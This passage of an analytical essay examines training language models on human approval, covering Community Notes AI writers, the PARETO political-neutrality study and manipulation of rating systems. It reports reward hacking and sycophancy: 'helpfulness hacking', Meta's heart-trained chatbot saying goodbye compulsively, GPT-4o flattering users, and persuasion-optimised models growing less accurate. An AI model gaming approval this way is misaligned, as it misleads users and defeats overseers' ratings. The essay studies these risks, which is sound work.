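Li and Bakker's results set a high baseline for RLCF. A general-purpose model with a careful prompt and no training on raters' ratings wrote notes that raters in the centre and on the left liked better than the average human note. The Community Writer's success therefore doesn't show that training CN Grok helped. A strong general model could achieve the same results with good filters, fast submission and a sensible choice of posts.

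The observations show that models can write thousands of notes a month that are accepted by human raters who have tended to disagree in the past. They also show that models sometimes write unnecessary notes on jokes. A model could learn to avoid this if it lost reward whenever raters thought a note was unnecessary, but a better filter might achieve the same thing. A true note can also fail to earn Helpful status, because that status measures agreement among raters.

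X may already have some of the data needed to separate the effect of training from the effect of filtering. When CN Grok and Grok 4.20 each produced a note that passed every rejector, the Community Writer submitted CN Grok's. On a random 10% of posts, it could submit the Grok 4.20 note too. Miller and colleagues don't report how the two models compared.

Even that comparison would be imperfect, because the models have different prompts and CN Grok's includes sources that users suggested. The rejectors would also have removed the weakest drafts from both models. If 40% of CN Grok's drafts passed and only 20% of Grok 4.20's did, the notes that passed might get similar ratings even though training had doubled the pass rate. X would need to publish the pass rates as well as the ratings.

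A cleaner experiment would compare three copies of one model: one with no further training, one trained on predicted average approval, and one trained on the predicted note intercept. All three would use the same prompt and have no rejectors. For each post, the experimenters would pick one copy at random and submit its note, so that timing and topic were the same on average. Comparing the first two copies would show whether learning from ratings helps at all. Comparing the second and third would show whether rewarding cross-group endorsement adds anything to rewarding popularity, especially if the results reported approval separately for left-leaning and right-leaning raters.

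The experiment wouldn't have to be large. Detecting a rise in the Helpful rate from 10% to 13% would take about 1,800 notes from each copy, or 5,400 in all. The Community Writer submitted notes on roughly 38,700 posts in four weeks, so at that pace X could collect enough in about four days. Outside researchers may not be able to run the experiment without X's cooperation, because X prohibits the use of its interfaces or content to train foundation or frontier models.

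## Whether one answer can win approval from opposing sides

Community Notes mostly deal with misleading posts, where a good source can often settle the matter. Chatbots also get questions that no source can settle because people disagree about values, such as whether abortion should be legal. It is less obvious that one answer to such a question could satisfy both sides.

### Maximum equal approval

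In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposes a standard for these answers called maximum equal approval. As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should say so. Stray took the idea from Wikipedia, whose editors aim for articles that all the main parties to a dispute accept as an accurate account of their views. People can approve of an answer in this sense without agreeing with all of it.

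Stray objects to the simpler standard that an AI should never change anyone's political views, because a model trained to meet it would have to hide good arguments, which sometimes change people's minds.

Stray and colleagues later gave the standard a formal definition. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the two sides' approval of answer y. The rule has two steps:

1. Discard any answer if another one does better with one side and at least as well with the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier.
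2. Among those, choose the answer with the smallest gap, |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|.

High approval and equal approval can pull apart, as two invented pairs of answers show.

| Available answers | Side 1 approves | Side 2 approves | Gap | Rule chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 0 | |
| B | 70% | 60% | 10 | B |
| C | 55% | 55% | 0 | C |
| D | 80% | 54% | 26 | |

Judged on equality alone, A would beat B, although both sides like B better. Step 1 prevents this by discarding A. Neither C nor D does better with both sides, so both remain after step 1, and C wins because its gap is smaller. Compared with D, C gets 25 points less approval on side 1 and one point more on side 2, so someone who cared only about total approval would choose D.

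If developers can try enough different wordings, some answer on the frontier should have exactly equal approval from both sides. The MaxMin rule would then choose that answer.

### The PARETO study

Stray and colleagues tested the standard in their survey on 20 American issues and released the ratings in May 2026 as the PARETO dataset. On gun control, for example, one side favoured stricter measures and the other favoured protecting broad Second Amendment rights. The ten prompts on each issue ranged from strongly in favour of a policy to strongly against it.

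GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick each wrote an ordinary answer to every prompt. GPT-5.4 also argued for each side separately, then wrote a balanced answer that gave both arguments equal space between a neutral opening and closing. The limit was about 150 words.

Each of the 7,434 participants read four answers on different issues, without knowing which model had written them, and responded to seven statements about each answer, for a total of 208,152 evaluations. The main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response", with "strongly disagree" counted as 0, "neither agree nor disagree" as 0.5 and "strongly agree" as 1. In the table, the conservative side means people who took the more conservative position on the issue, whatever their party.

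| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues on which it came closest to the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |

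The balanced answers did best. Compared with GPT's ordinary answers, their approval was 0.08 higher among conservatives and 0.03 lower among liberals. Equal approval is not enough. Conservatives and liberals approved of Grok's ordinary answers almost equally, but on 19 of the 20 issues another answer did better with one side and no worse with the other.

On average, each side rated the balanced answer only 0.06 lower than an answer that argued for that side. When participants judged whether the answer was fair, the difference was 2% or less.

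On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. This is good evidence that opponents can accept the same text, but 0.60 is not a high score. A side would reach it if 70% agreed with the statement and 30% disagreed, or if 40% agreed and everyone else was neutral. The averages therefore don't show what percentage of each side approved, which is the measure in Stray's original definition. They also combine ten prompts per issue, so an answer type with a good average may have failed on some of them.

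Approval was harder to win on abortion and healthcare. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative argument. On moving money from the police to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14%. Stray and colleagues attribute the lower approval to people who object to including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Emotionally or politically charged prompts also led to lower approval than neutral ones, so a model may do worst with the users who feel most strongly.

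### Perceived slant and instructions to be neutral

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied whether Americans thought that language models favoured one party. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, who compared answers from 24 models on 30 topics. Both Democrats and Republicans thought that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's.

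The researchers then instructed models to take a neutral stance. On the death penalty, for example, a Google model acknowledged uncertainty and gave strong arguments on both sides. Participants found such answers less biased and of higher quality, and were more likely to trust them. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025).

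Low perceived slant is a weaker standard than maximum equal approval, because a model that refuses to answer may favour neither party without winning approval from either. However, both studies found that a prompt can make answers more acceptable to conservatives without further training. Prompting alone is therefore a baseline for any trained model, as with notes on X.

The studies differ about Grok. Participants in the 2025 study saw a strong left-leaning slant in models from xAI, its developer, and Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Grok ranked as the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. In PARETO, Grok's answers had no clear lean on average, but they did better with liberals on abortion and with conservatives on deportation. The two projects tested different versions and asked different questions, so their results don't show whether xAI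 changed the model's politics.

### Earlier systems that wrote for divided groups

Before these surveys, researchers at DeepMind had trained models to write statements for small groups whose members disagreed (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*). They divided 3,211 people in the United Kingdom into 746 groups. Each member wrote an opinion on the group's question, such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters drafted 16 statements from these opinions. A reward model then predicted how much each member would agree with each draft, based on that member's written opinion.

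To rank the drafts, the system combined the predictions with a welfare function:

W = [(1/n) · Σ u_i^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here u_i is member i's predicted agreement, n is the number of members, and α sets how much weight low scores get. At α = 0, W is the average score. W approaches the geometric mean used in Nash welfare as α approaches 1, and the lowest score as α grows without limit.

In the experiment, the choice of welfare function made no reliable difference to the average or lowest rating. This may be because the 16 drafts each function had to choose from all blended the opinions in a similar way.

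The version that maximised the average beat prompted models without this training more than 70% of the time. Participants also preferred its best statement to the best opinion from another group member 65% of the time, but the comparison is weak because members had not written their opinions to win agreement. On questions that had divided a group, at least one statement won some agreement from every member in 40.8% of rounds.

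The system sometimes left out a member's opinion without telling anyone. Those members rated their agreement with the resulting statements about half a point lower on a seven-point scale, so the statements reflected the particular group's opinions and were not just generally appealing.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed this into the Habermas Machine and tested it in a project with 5,734 British participants. They replaced the welfare function with a simulated ranked vote. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* explains that this avoids comparing how strongly different people feel.

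To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44% of the time. The machine wrote longer statements, but they still had stronger endorsement when the researchers adjusted for length. The machine's lead was modest, and the study compared it only with amateurs, not professional mediators.

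When the machine revised a winning statement in response to criticism, participants preferred the revision in about two-thirds of cases. The researchers also estimated how much the minority's opinions influenced each statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the critiques. These weights describe the content of the statements and don't show whether the minority approved of them.

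Participants' own views also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not increase in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. Majorities gained support somewhat more often than minorities, in 29–32% of rounds compared with 20–26%. In a further test with 200 people selected to represent the British population, groups also moved closer together overall, though views on Brexit did not move.

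The voting rule does not protect minorities. The machine uses the Schulze method, which always picks a statement that beats every other head to head, if there is one. If three members of a group of five rank the same statement first, it wins even if the other two hate it. The minority's extra influence must therefore have come from the drafts and critiques. *Habermolt* (2026) keeps the Schulze method but lets each participant's AI agent add a statement when it judges an important position is missing, so a central model no longer controls which statements are ranked.

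### Whether neutrality is possible or desirable

Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible But Here Is How to Approximate It* (2025) that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable. *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI brief by the same researchers, gives several reasons. What seems neutral to one person may seem biased to another, a moderate view is still a political position, and developers' choices throughout a model's design can introduce bias. But the researchers think neutrality can be a matter of degree, so developers can still try to approximate it.

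Maximum equal approval avoids part of this objection because it depends only on what people on each side accept and doesn't assume that the midpoint between left and right is neutral. But somebody still has to define the sides. PARETO grouped people who wanted abortion to be illegal in all cases with people who wanted it to be illegal in most cases, so an answer could satisfy those who would allow some exceptions while offending those who would allow none.

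Stray and colleagues suggest finding the sides with a clustering method. If it selects k positions, it guarantees representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. Stray thinks three to five groups may be the practical limit for surveys. With five, a group smaller than 20% of the population would have no such guarantee.

Another objection is that balance favours the existing range of opinion. In 1850, a survey would probably have found few supporters of votes for women, so an answer balanced between the main positions might have left their view out. Hall acknowledges that neutral answers could reinforce the status quo and, as Harrison reports, sees "no clean solution". Critics of formal equality argue that treating a powerful group and an oppressed one alike can preserve the difference in power.

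Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval gives a small side as much influence as a large one, which often helps people with less power. They also argue that openly favouring the weaker side would drive the other side to other sources of information, and that people often disagree about which side is weaker. The first argument is persuasive for a group that counts as a side, but equal approval doesn't help a group that is too small or too new to qualify. Stray and colleagues accept that unequal approval may sometimes be the better goal.

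They also expect the standard to encourage accuracy, since each side should object to misleading arguments from the other. PARETO does not test this, because its issues are mainly about values.

### Use as a training reward

No published training run appears to have used maximum equal approval, PARETO's ratings or perceived slant as a reward. The two DeepMind systems came close. Each had a reward model that predicted individual agreement, but used the predictions to choose among finished drafts. The models that wrote the drafts learned from statements participants had rated highly for quality, and Bakker and colleagues deliberately did not select them by agreement.

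More recent training runs pursue related goals with other signals:

- *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* rewards balance as an AI judge sees it, without ratings from people on the two sides.
- *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) fine-tunes a model on political texts labelled from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, then uses the label "UNBIASED" to ask for even-handed answers. The labels describe the viewpoint of each text, not who approved of it.
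- *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write consensus statements even when the input contains malicious instructions. The model earns rewards for using the right format, staying close to a reference statement and matching the majority's position. Winning over the minority earns nothing extra.

A reward for maximum equal approval would depend on predicted ratings. In February 2025, Stray thought enough data would probably make such predictions possible. Three months later, Hall said AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately. PARETO provides 29,736 cases in which a person stated a position and then judged an answer. Developers can now use them to test such predictions, at least for Americans on these 20 issues.

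## What a model learns when approval is the target

People sometimes approve of false statements and advice that harms them. Light training on approval may still improve a model, because people usually prefer true statements to false ones. Strong optimisation is riskier, because the model is more likely to learn which false statements and harmful advice win approval.

In an invented example, 90% of a model's drafts are accurate. Accurate drafts have an average predicted approval of 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Inaccurate drafts average 0.45, but their standard deviation is 0.15, because a writer who ignores the facts has more ways to please or annoy. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the share of selected drafts that are accurate depends on how strictly the developer selects for predicted approval.

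| Minimum predicted approval | Share of all drafts that reach it | Share of those that are inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 16% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 2.5% | 19% |
| 0.8 | 0.2% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 0.02% | 83% |

Accurate drafts score higher on average, but most drafts with the very highest scores are false. Requiring approval from both sides doesn't help if the same features make a false draft appeal to both.

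### Helpfulness hacking

Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model trained to maximise helpfulness scores learns to write persuasive notes that seem neutral but are wrong. They expect the risk to grow as models improve, because a capable model can assemble apparently solid evidence for almost any claim. They offer no measurements, and the closest evidence comes from chatbots trained on individual users' approval, with no requirement that opposing sides agree.

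Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Llama 3 model on Love reactions, the hearts that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to its messages. About one message in 1,000 gets a heart. The team chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, and combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to one of three models that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts.

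| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Training made the model more cheerful and more inclined to say goodbye. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The model learned to say goodbye whether or not the conversation was over. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the one with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply when a user typed gibberish.

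Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little on a Bradley-Terry scale because it has no fixed zero. With the larger drop, 0.25 points, the helpfulness model would give the baseline's answer about a 56% chance of being preferred in a typical comparison. That loss is modest, but the gain was small too, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. They also found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. The heart reward therefore did little to discourage a popular falsehood, although their results for the three models include no measure of accuracy.

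OpenAI had a more serious problem in April 2025 with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), after an update, GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, including some to the model's memory of users, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings were therefore probably only part of the cause.

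Before the release, OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured approval, which the model had already learned to gain.

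OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, also pointed out that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. Letting users choose a personality would address that problem, but some would choose one that flatters them.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Experiments on political persuasion measure the effect on accuracy more directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion, then used it to select the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With open Llama models, this increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations, without the reward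 model, made them 4.9 points more accurate but not clearly more persuasive.

The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The reward model favoured replies with more checkable claims, and accuracy tended to fall as the models made more of them. Training can therefore make a model less truthful even if it doesn't reward false claims more than true ones.

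Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that AI shifted opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

The people in these conversations could barely tell when their partner was wrong. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with feeling that they had learned a lot, which probably influences ratings. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but this does little to protect a reward signal based on immediate ratings.

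The tie under length limits is somewhat reassuring for Community Notes, because a 280-character note has room for only a few claims. A chatbot trained on cross-group endorsement would have no length limit unless its developer set one.

### Why bland text wins

The bland style that Li and colleagues fear, which they call "optimally inoffensive", can score higher than a more specific note that gives readers more information. Suppose one draft reads "The author invented the data, and the journal retracted the study", and another reads "The journal has retracted the study". Supporters of the correction rate the first draft 0.9 and the second 0.8, while opponents rate them 0.5 and 0.7. In the simplified Community Notes example, the intercepts are 0.53 and 0.58, so the vaguer draft scores higher. If the reference model writes both equally often and β is 0.01, the trained policy will produce the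 vaguer one about 99% of the time.

Removing an insult this way deprives readers of nothing, but in this example they no longer learn why the journal retracted the study.

No published study appears to have measured whether notes become more alike as their writers learn from ratings. Indirect evidence suggests that AI notes are more restrained. Purnell found that when raters marked a note not helpful, they called it argumentative or biased 12.1 percentage points less often if AI had written it. But restrained notes can still vary in style and content, and raters' tags don't measure that variety.

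Training for approval doesn't always make a model bland. Training on users' heart reactions pushed Meta's chatbot towards a gushing style, with more exclamation marks. The style a model learns depends on whose approval counts, and a reward that requires agreement between opponents gives a writer more reason to be cautious.

The novelty bonus that Li and colleagues propose might widen the range of notes, but nobody appears to have tested it in RLCF. A model could earn the bonus with odd phrasing while still leaving out the invented data. Li and colleagues also suggest grouping near-identical drafts and showing raters a few different ones. Raters could then judge the blunter draft for themselves, although this would take longer than rating a single note.

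### Silence on contested subjects

An accurate, neutrally worded correction may still fail to win agreement. DiResta, who has studied rumours over several election cycles, built an AI note writer for the 2026 US midterms. Several models select posts, draft notes and check one another's work, and she approves each note before raters see it.

Finding evidence was harder than she expected. Every note needs a link to a source, but many state and local government websites block automated access. Election officials also answer rumours on Facebook or X, where her bot often can't read the reply, so it has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information.

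Good evidence may not be enough for a note to be rated Helpful. DiResta describes an earlier case from the Los Angeles mayoral election. A right-wing influencer screenshotted the Associated Press website while it was updating ballot counts, and Elon Musk and others amplified claims that the changing numbers showed the count was rigged against candidate Spencer Pratt. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed this, and fact-checkers quickly explained what had happened. People and AI writers proposed notes, but none reached Helpful status.

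Most notes never get a decision. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that 88% are stuck at Needs More Ratings, a share that has been fairly stable for three years. Partisan deadlock is only one reason. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, examined 529,847 notes that met every condition of the core algorithm except the minimum intercept. About a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. In the current system, the penalty on the intercept works as if each note started with about nine neutral ratings:

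note intercept = r̄ · k / (k + 9)

Here k is the number of real ratings, and r̄ is their average after subtracting what the raters' leniency and viewpoints explain. To reach an intercept of 0.40, a note with ten ratings needs an r̄ of 0.76, while a note with 100 needs 0.44. The other two-thirds of the notes would have stayed hidden no matter how many more ratings of the same kind they received.

Purnell found a similar split among AI notes without a verdict. The filter for one-sided support held back about twice as many of them as a lack of ratings did.

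In Purnell's data, human and AI notes each reached Helpful status less often on politics (5.7% and 15.8%, respectively) than across all subjects. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that about a quarter of the 6,519 notes published on Meta's platforms in the month before the midterms were about US politics. But many of the notes Mantzarlis reviewed gave opinions or unnecessary context, so the number of published notes overstates how many false claims they corrected.

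A writer rewarded for Helpful notes has a reason to avoid contested subjects. Suppose it can write 100 notes a day, and 20% of its notes on ordinary posts become Helpful, compared with 5% on partisan posts. If it writes only about ordinary posts, it gets 20 Helpful notes a day. If it divides its notes equally between the two, it gets 12 or 13. On X, the smaller share of Helpful notes would also reduce the number of notes it may submit.

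Training would teach the model to avoid partisan notes only if it could choose its posts or decline to write. If it had to write about every post it received, their low success rate would not matter, because the reward would only favour some drafts over others for the same post. Even then, the model might get a higher reward by correcting a minor detail that nobody disputes and ignoring the main claim.

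A model that avoids a subject also loses the ratings that could correct the avoidance, because people can't rate notes it never writes. A developer could reduce the problem by comparing each note's score with the usual score for its subject, so that a 10% success rate on partisan posts would count as good.

### Whether agreement between opponents is a better test

Cross-group endorsement should still screen out flattery better than individual approval does. When users rate their own conversations, the person judging the answer is also the person it flatters. A woman who blames her ex-husband for their divorce may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with her, but his friends would be less likely to approve. The Community Notes formula gives little weight to such one-sided approval.

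Accuracy studies offer some support. Laprevotte cites research in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. *Fact-check?* (2026) covers 19,042 posts that people asked Grok to verify, and compares Grok's verdicts with the posts' notes.

| Outcome | Posts Grok judged inaccurate | Posts Grok judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wrote a note flagging the post | 25.4% | 10.0% |
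| Of those posts, share with such a note on display | 27.5% | 15.5% |
| Share of all posts with a displayed note | 7.0% | 1.6% |

Writers and raters both favoured notes on inaccurate posts, but the writers' choices made more difference. Inaccurate posts were 2.5 times as likely as accurate ones to get a note, and their notes were 1.8 times as likely to be displayed as notes on accurate posts. An AI writer that chose posts by how likely a note was to be approved could therefore weaken the filtering that writers do when they choose posts, even if raters remained as careful as before.

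Grok's verdicts may be wrong, and some notes on accurate posts are reasonable. Of the displayed notes on posts that Grok judged true, 37.4% added context or dealt with framing, outdated information or side details, without disputing the main claim. More importantly, neither study compares these notes with notes chosen by simple popularity, so the results suggest that published notes are usually sound but don't show that the bridging rule is the reason. The results also don't separate out notes written by a model trained to maximise the bridging score.

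Agreement between opponents does not protect against an error that both sides share. Suppose 80% of people on each side believe the myth that humans use only a tenth of their brains. A note that repeats it could get an average rating of 0.8 from each side, which would give it an intercept of 0.63 in the simplified example. A bridging reward gives lower scores to errors that please only one side, so a model that learns to exploit it would favour errors that please both.

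Raters do miss errors. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 check 634 health notes that had reached Helpful status. It judged that 89% of the notes cited relevant evidence, but only 75% of all the notes cited relevant evidence and represented it correctly. One note corrected a false claim that the American Heart Association had linked vaccines to heart disease, but the source it cited did not mention COVID-19 vaccines. Two human experts reviewed 89 notes with relevant but misrepresented sources and found unsupported claims, misreadings and overgeneralisations.

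This does not contradict the 98% figure for vaccine notes, since a note can make a true statement and cite a source that doesn't support it. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. Their results show that raters overlook bad sourcing, but the study didn't vary the fluency of notes to test whether fluency was the cause.

### Checks other than approval

One safeguard is to check a note's sources before considering approval. Wu and colleagues check whether the evidence is relevant, then whether the note represents it correctly, and only then whether the note is helpful. A note that fails any check fails overall. EvoNote, by Fu and colleagues, applies a length limit and then the same checks.

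Requiring a minimum accuracy works differently from adding an accuracy score to the reward. Suppose one draft scores 0.8 for approval and 0.5 for accuracy, and another scores 0.5 and 1.0. If accuracy has half the weight of approval, the totals are 1.05 and 1.00, so the less accurate draft gets the higher reward. A minimum accuracy of 0.9 would rule that draft out however popular it was. Han and colleagues recommend a similar approach for hearts, which would count only when an answer also had a high helpfulness score.

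Strict evidence checks don't have to make notes worse. OpenAI's o3 model, finding its own sources, wrote notes that passed both checks 94% of the time on posts where a human note had reached Helpful status. The human notes passed 75% of the time. In a separate comparison of 100 pairs, which also included rejected human notes, annotators preferred the o3 note 87% of the time.

However, a model trained against an AI checker may also learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. The checks test whether a note is faithful to its sources, not whether the sources are right. Rewarding accuracy requires someone to know the truth. Some election rumours turn out to be true, and as DiResta points out, somebody has to investigate a new one first.

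Raters could also get help from a debate between two AIs, as Li and colleagues suggest. One AI would attack a note, looking for misused sources and counter-evidence, while the other defended it, and a human rater would decide between them. This might reveal errors that raters would miss alone, but the persuasion experiments give reason for caution, since two AIs could make far more claims than a volunteer can check. Wu and colleagues suggest requiring people to inspect particular passages of the evidence before they approve a note. That is simpler, but it would slow down each rating, and most notes already lack a verdict.

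Laprevotte proposes a rule for publishing notes with fewer ratings. A note would go public once its support from each side was at least as strong as that of several notes X had already published, and its opposition was no stronger. In a test on 857,256 past notes, the rule reproduced 75.4% of X's decisions to publish and added 35,945 notes. A separate sample of raters found the added notes about as helpful as those that only X's own system would have published. The rule could reduce the number of notes held back by too few ratings, but it still relies on approval and would not catch an error that raters on both sides share.

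After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases and block a model over bad behaviour even if users liked it. This policy protects users from a model that has learned to please them, but it also lets the company's staff overrule users' preferences.

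## How small groups and platform owners can gain control of the signal

A small group can gain control of the training signal even when the community's ratings formally determine it. Its members may rate far more often than everyone else, coordinate their ratings, earn extra weight under the platform's rules, or own the platform. Most of the evidence comes from Community Notes, because X publishes the ratings. Such groups would also influence a model trained on those ratings.

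### A few people supply most of the ratings

*Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 184 million ratings by about 1.3 million people from January 2021 to December 2025. About 20% of the raters gave 80% of the ratings, so on average they rated 16 times as often as the others. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone rates equally often and close to 1 when one person gives nearly all the ratings, rose from 0.69 in 2021 to 0.78 in 2022 and has stayed near that level.

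Each person can rate a note only once, so heavy raters influence more notes but have no extra influence over any single note. Nudo and colleagues deleted the ten most active raters and reran X's algorithm. Of 152,565 notes with Helpful status, 4,587 (3%) lost it. When they deleted the 10,000 most active raters, about 0.8% of the total, only 69% of the notes that had Not Helpful status before or after the deletion had it both times.

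These reruns show that thousands of public notes depend on whether ten people take part. They don't show that the heavy raters did anything wrong. Many notes score close to a threshold, and the researchers didn't compare the results with deleting the same number of ratings at random.

The most active raters also differ from the rest. Nudo and colleagues inferred political leanings from how people rated notes on posts by Democrats and Republicans. Raters as a whole leaned slightly Democratic, while the most active tenth split more sharply into two camps and leaned Republican. Heavy raters also kept rating notes on the same authors' posts. The number of different authors levelled off at about 430, compared with 970 when the researchers shuffled the authors at random. This part of the study covers only notes on posts by authors with a known party leaning, which received about a tenth of all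 ratings.

The bridging formula prevents the larger side from winning by numbers alone, but it doesn't ensure that a side's most active raters are typical of that side. If moderate conservatives rarely rate, the conservative average will mostly reflect the views of committed partisans. In RLCF, a reward model that gives every rating equal weight would also get 80% of its examples from 20% of the raters. Averaging the training loss within each rater before averaging across raters, as Sana and colleagues did with PRISM, would cut those raters' share of the loss to 20%.

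Note writing can also be concentrated among a few contributors. Indicator found that the most active contributor had ties to Web3 Antivirus, a cybersecurity start-up that uses an automated process to post notes about cryptocurrency scams. These warnings may well be useful, but contributors appear under pseudonyms, so readers couldn't see the commercial connection.

### Organised raters

Some raters may try to suppress good notes, but this is hard to measure with real data because nobody knows raters' intentions. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested X's algorithm on simulated ratings. Each data set had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. Honest raters responded to a note's quality and to its match with their own viewpoint. Bad raters did the same, except that they marked down notes good enough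 for public display.

When about 12% of raters marked down every good note, without coordinating, the system hid every helpful note and published only unhelpful ones. In a second test, bad raters targeted only good notes that leaned one way. When they made up about 20% of the pool, they suppressed all of those notes and left the others almost untouched. The share of targeted notes that reached the public fell from about 20% to 1%. When honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, bad raters could suppress nine in ten of the targeted good notes with as few as 5% of the pool.

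X's algorithm has a filter that removes people whose ratings match the final outcome less than two-thirds of the time. In the simulation, the filter caught most bad raters when they were rare. Once they made up more than about 12% of the pool, their ratings changed the outcomes and so looked accurate.

The percentages are less alarming given how many people they represent. X's data contained about 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be nearly 58,000. The simulated bad raters also knew exactly how good each note was, which real ones wouldn't. Much of the weakness seems to come from a shortage of ratings. With no bad raters, the algorithm still hid about 30–40% of helpful notes in the baseline simulation, but only 1.3% in a smaller test where every rater rated every note.

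A group that cares about only a few posts needs far fewer people. Indicator identified five accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK election to protect posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts tied to the Conservative Party. Two of the five were active almost exclusively during the election. The group voted against 97% of the corrective notes on 84 posts and added notes claiming that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. The corrective notes lost their Helpful status more often than usual.

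The accounts may not have caused all of those losses. Political notes often lose Helpful status anyway, and Indicator acknowledges that some of the group's objections were right and some of its efforts failed. Nobody has established who ran the accounts, and neither X nor the Conservative Party answered Indicator's questions.

In the simplified scoring example, five people could take a note off display. Suppose a note has ten raters on each side and each side's average rating is 0.65, which gives the note an intercept of 0.48. If five more people on one side rate it zero, the intercept falls to 0.37, below the display threshold of 0.40. With 50 raters on each side, the same five zeros would lower the intercept only to 0.45, and the note would stay on display.

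Attracting more raters is therefore a defence. Truong and colleagues also suggest encouraging people to rate notes from both sides and watching for a sudden fall in the number of published notes that favour one side. Detecting such a fall requires the platform to know which side each note favours, and the algorithm's estimates of this became less accurate under attack.

### Why an honest rating may not pay

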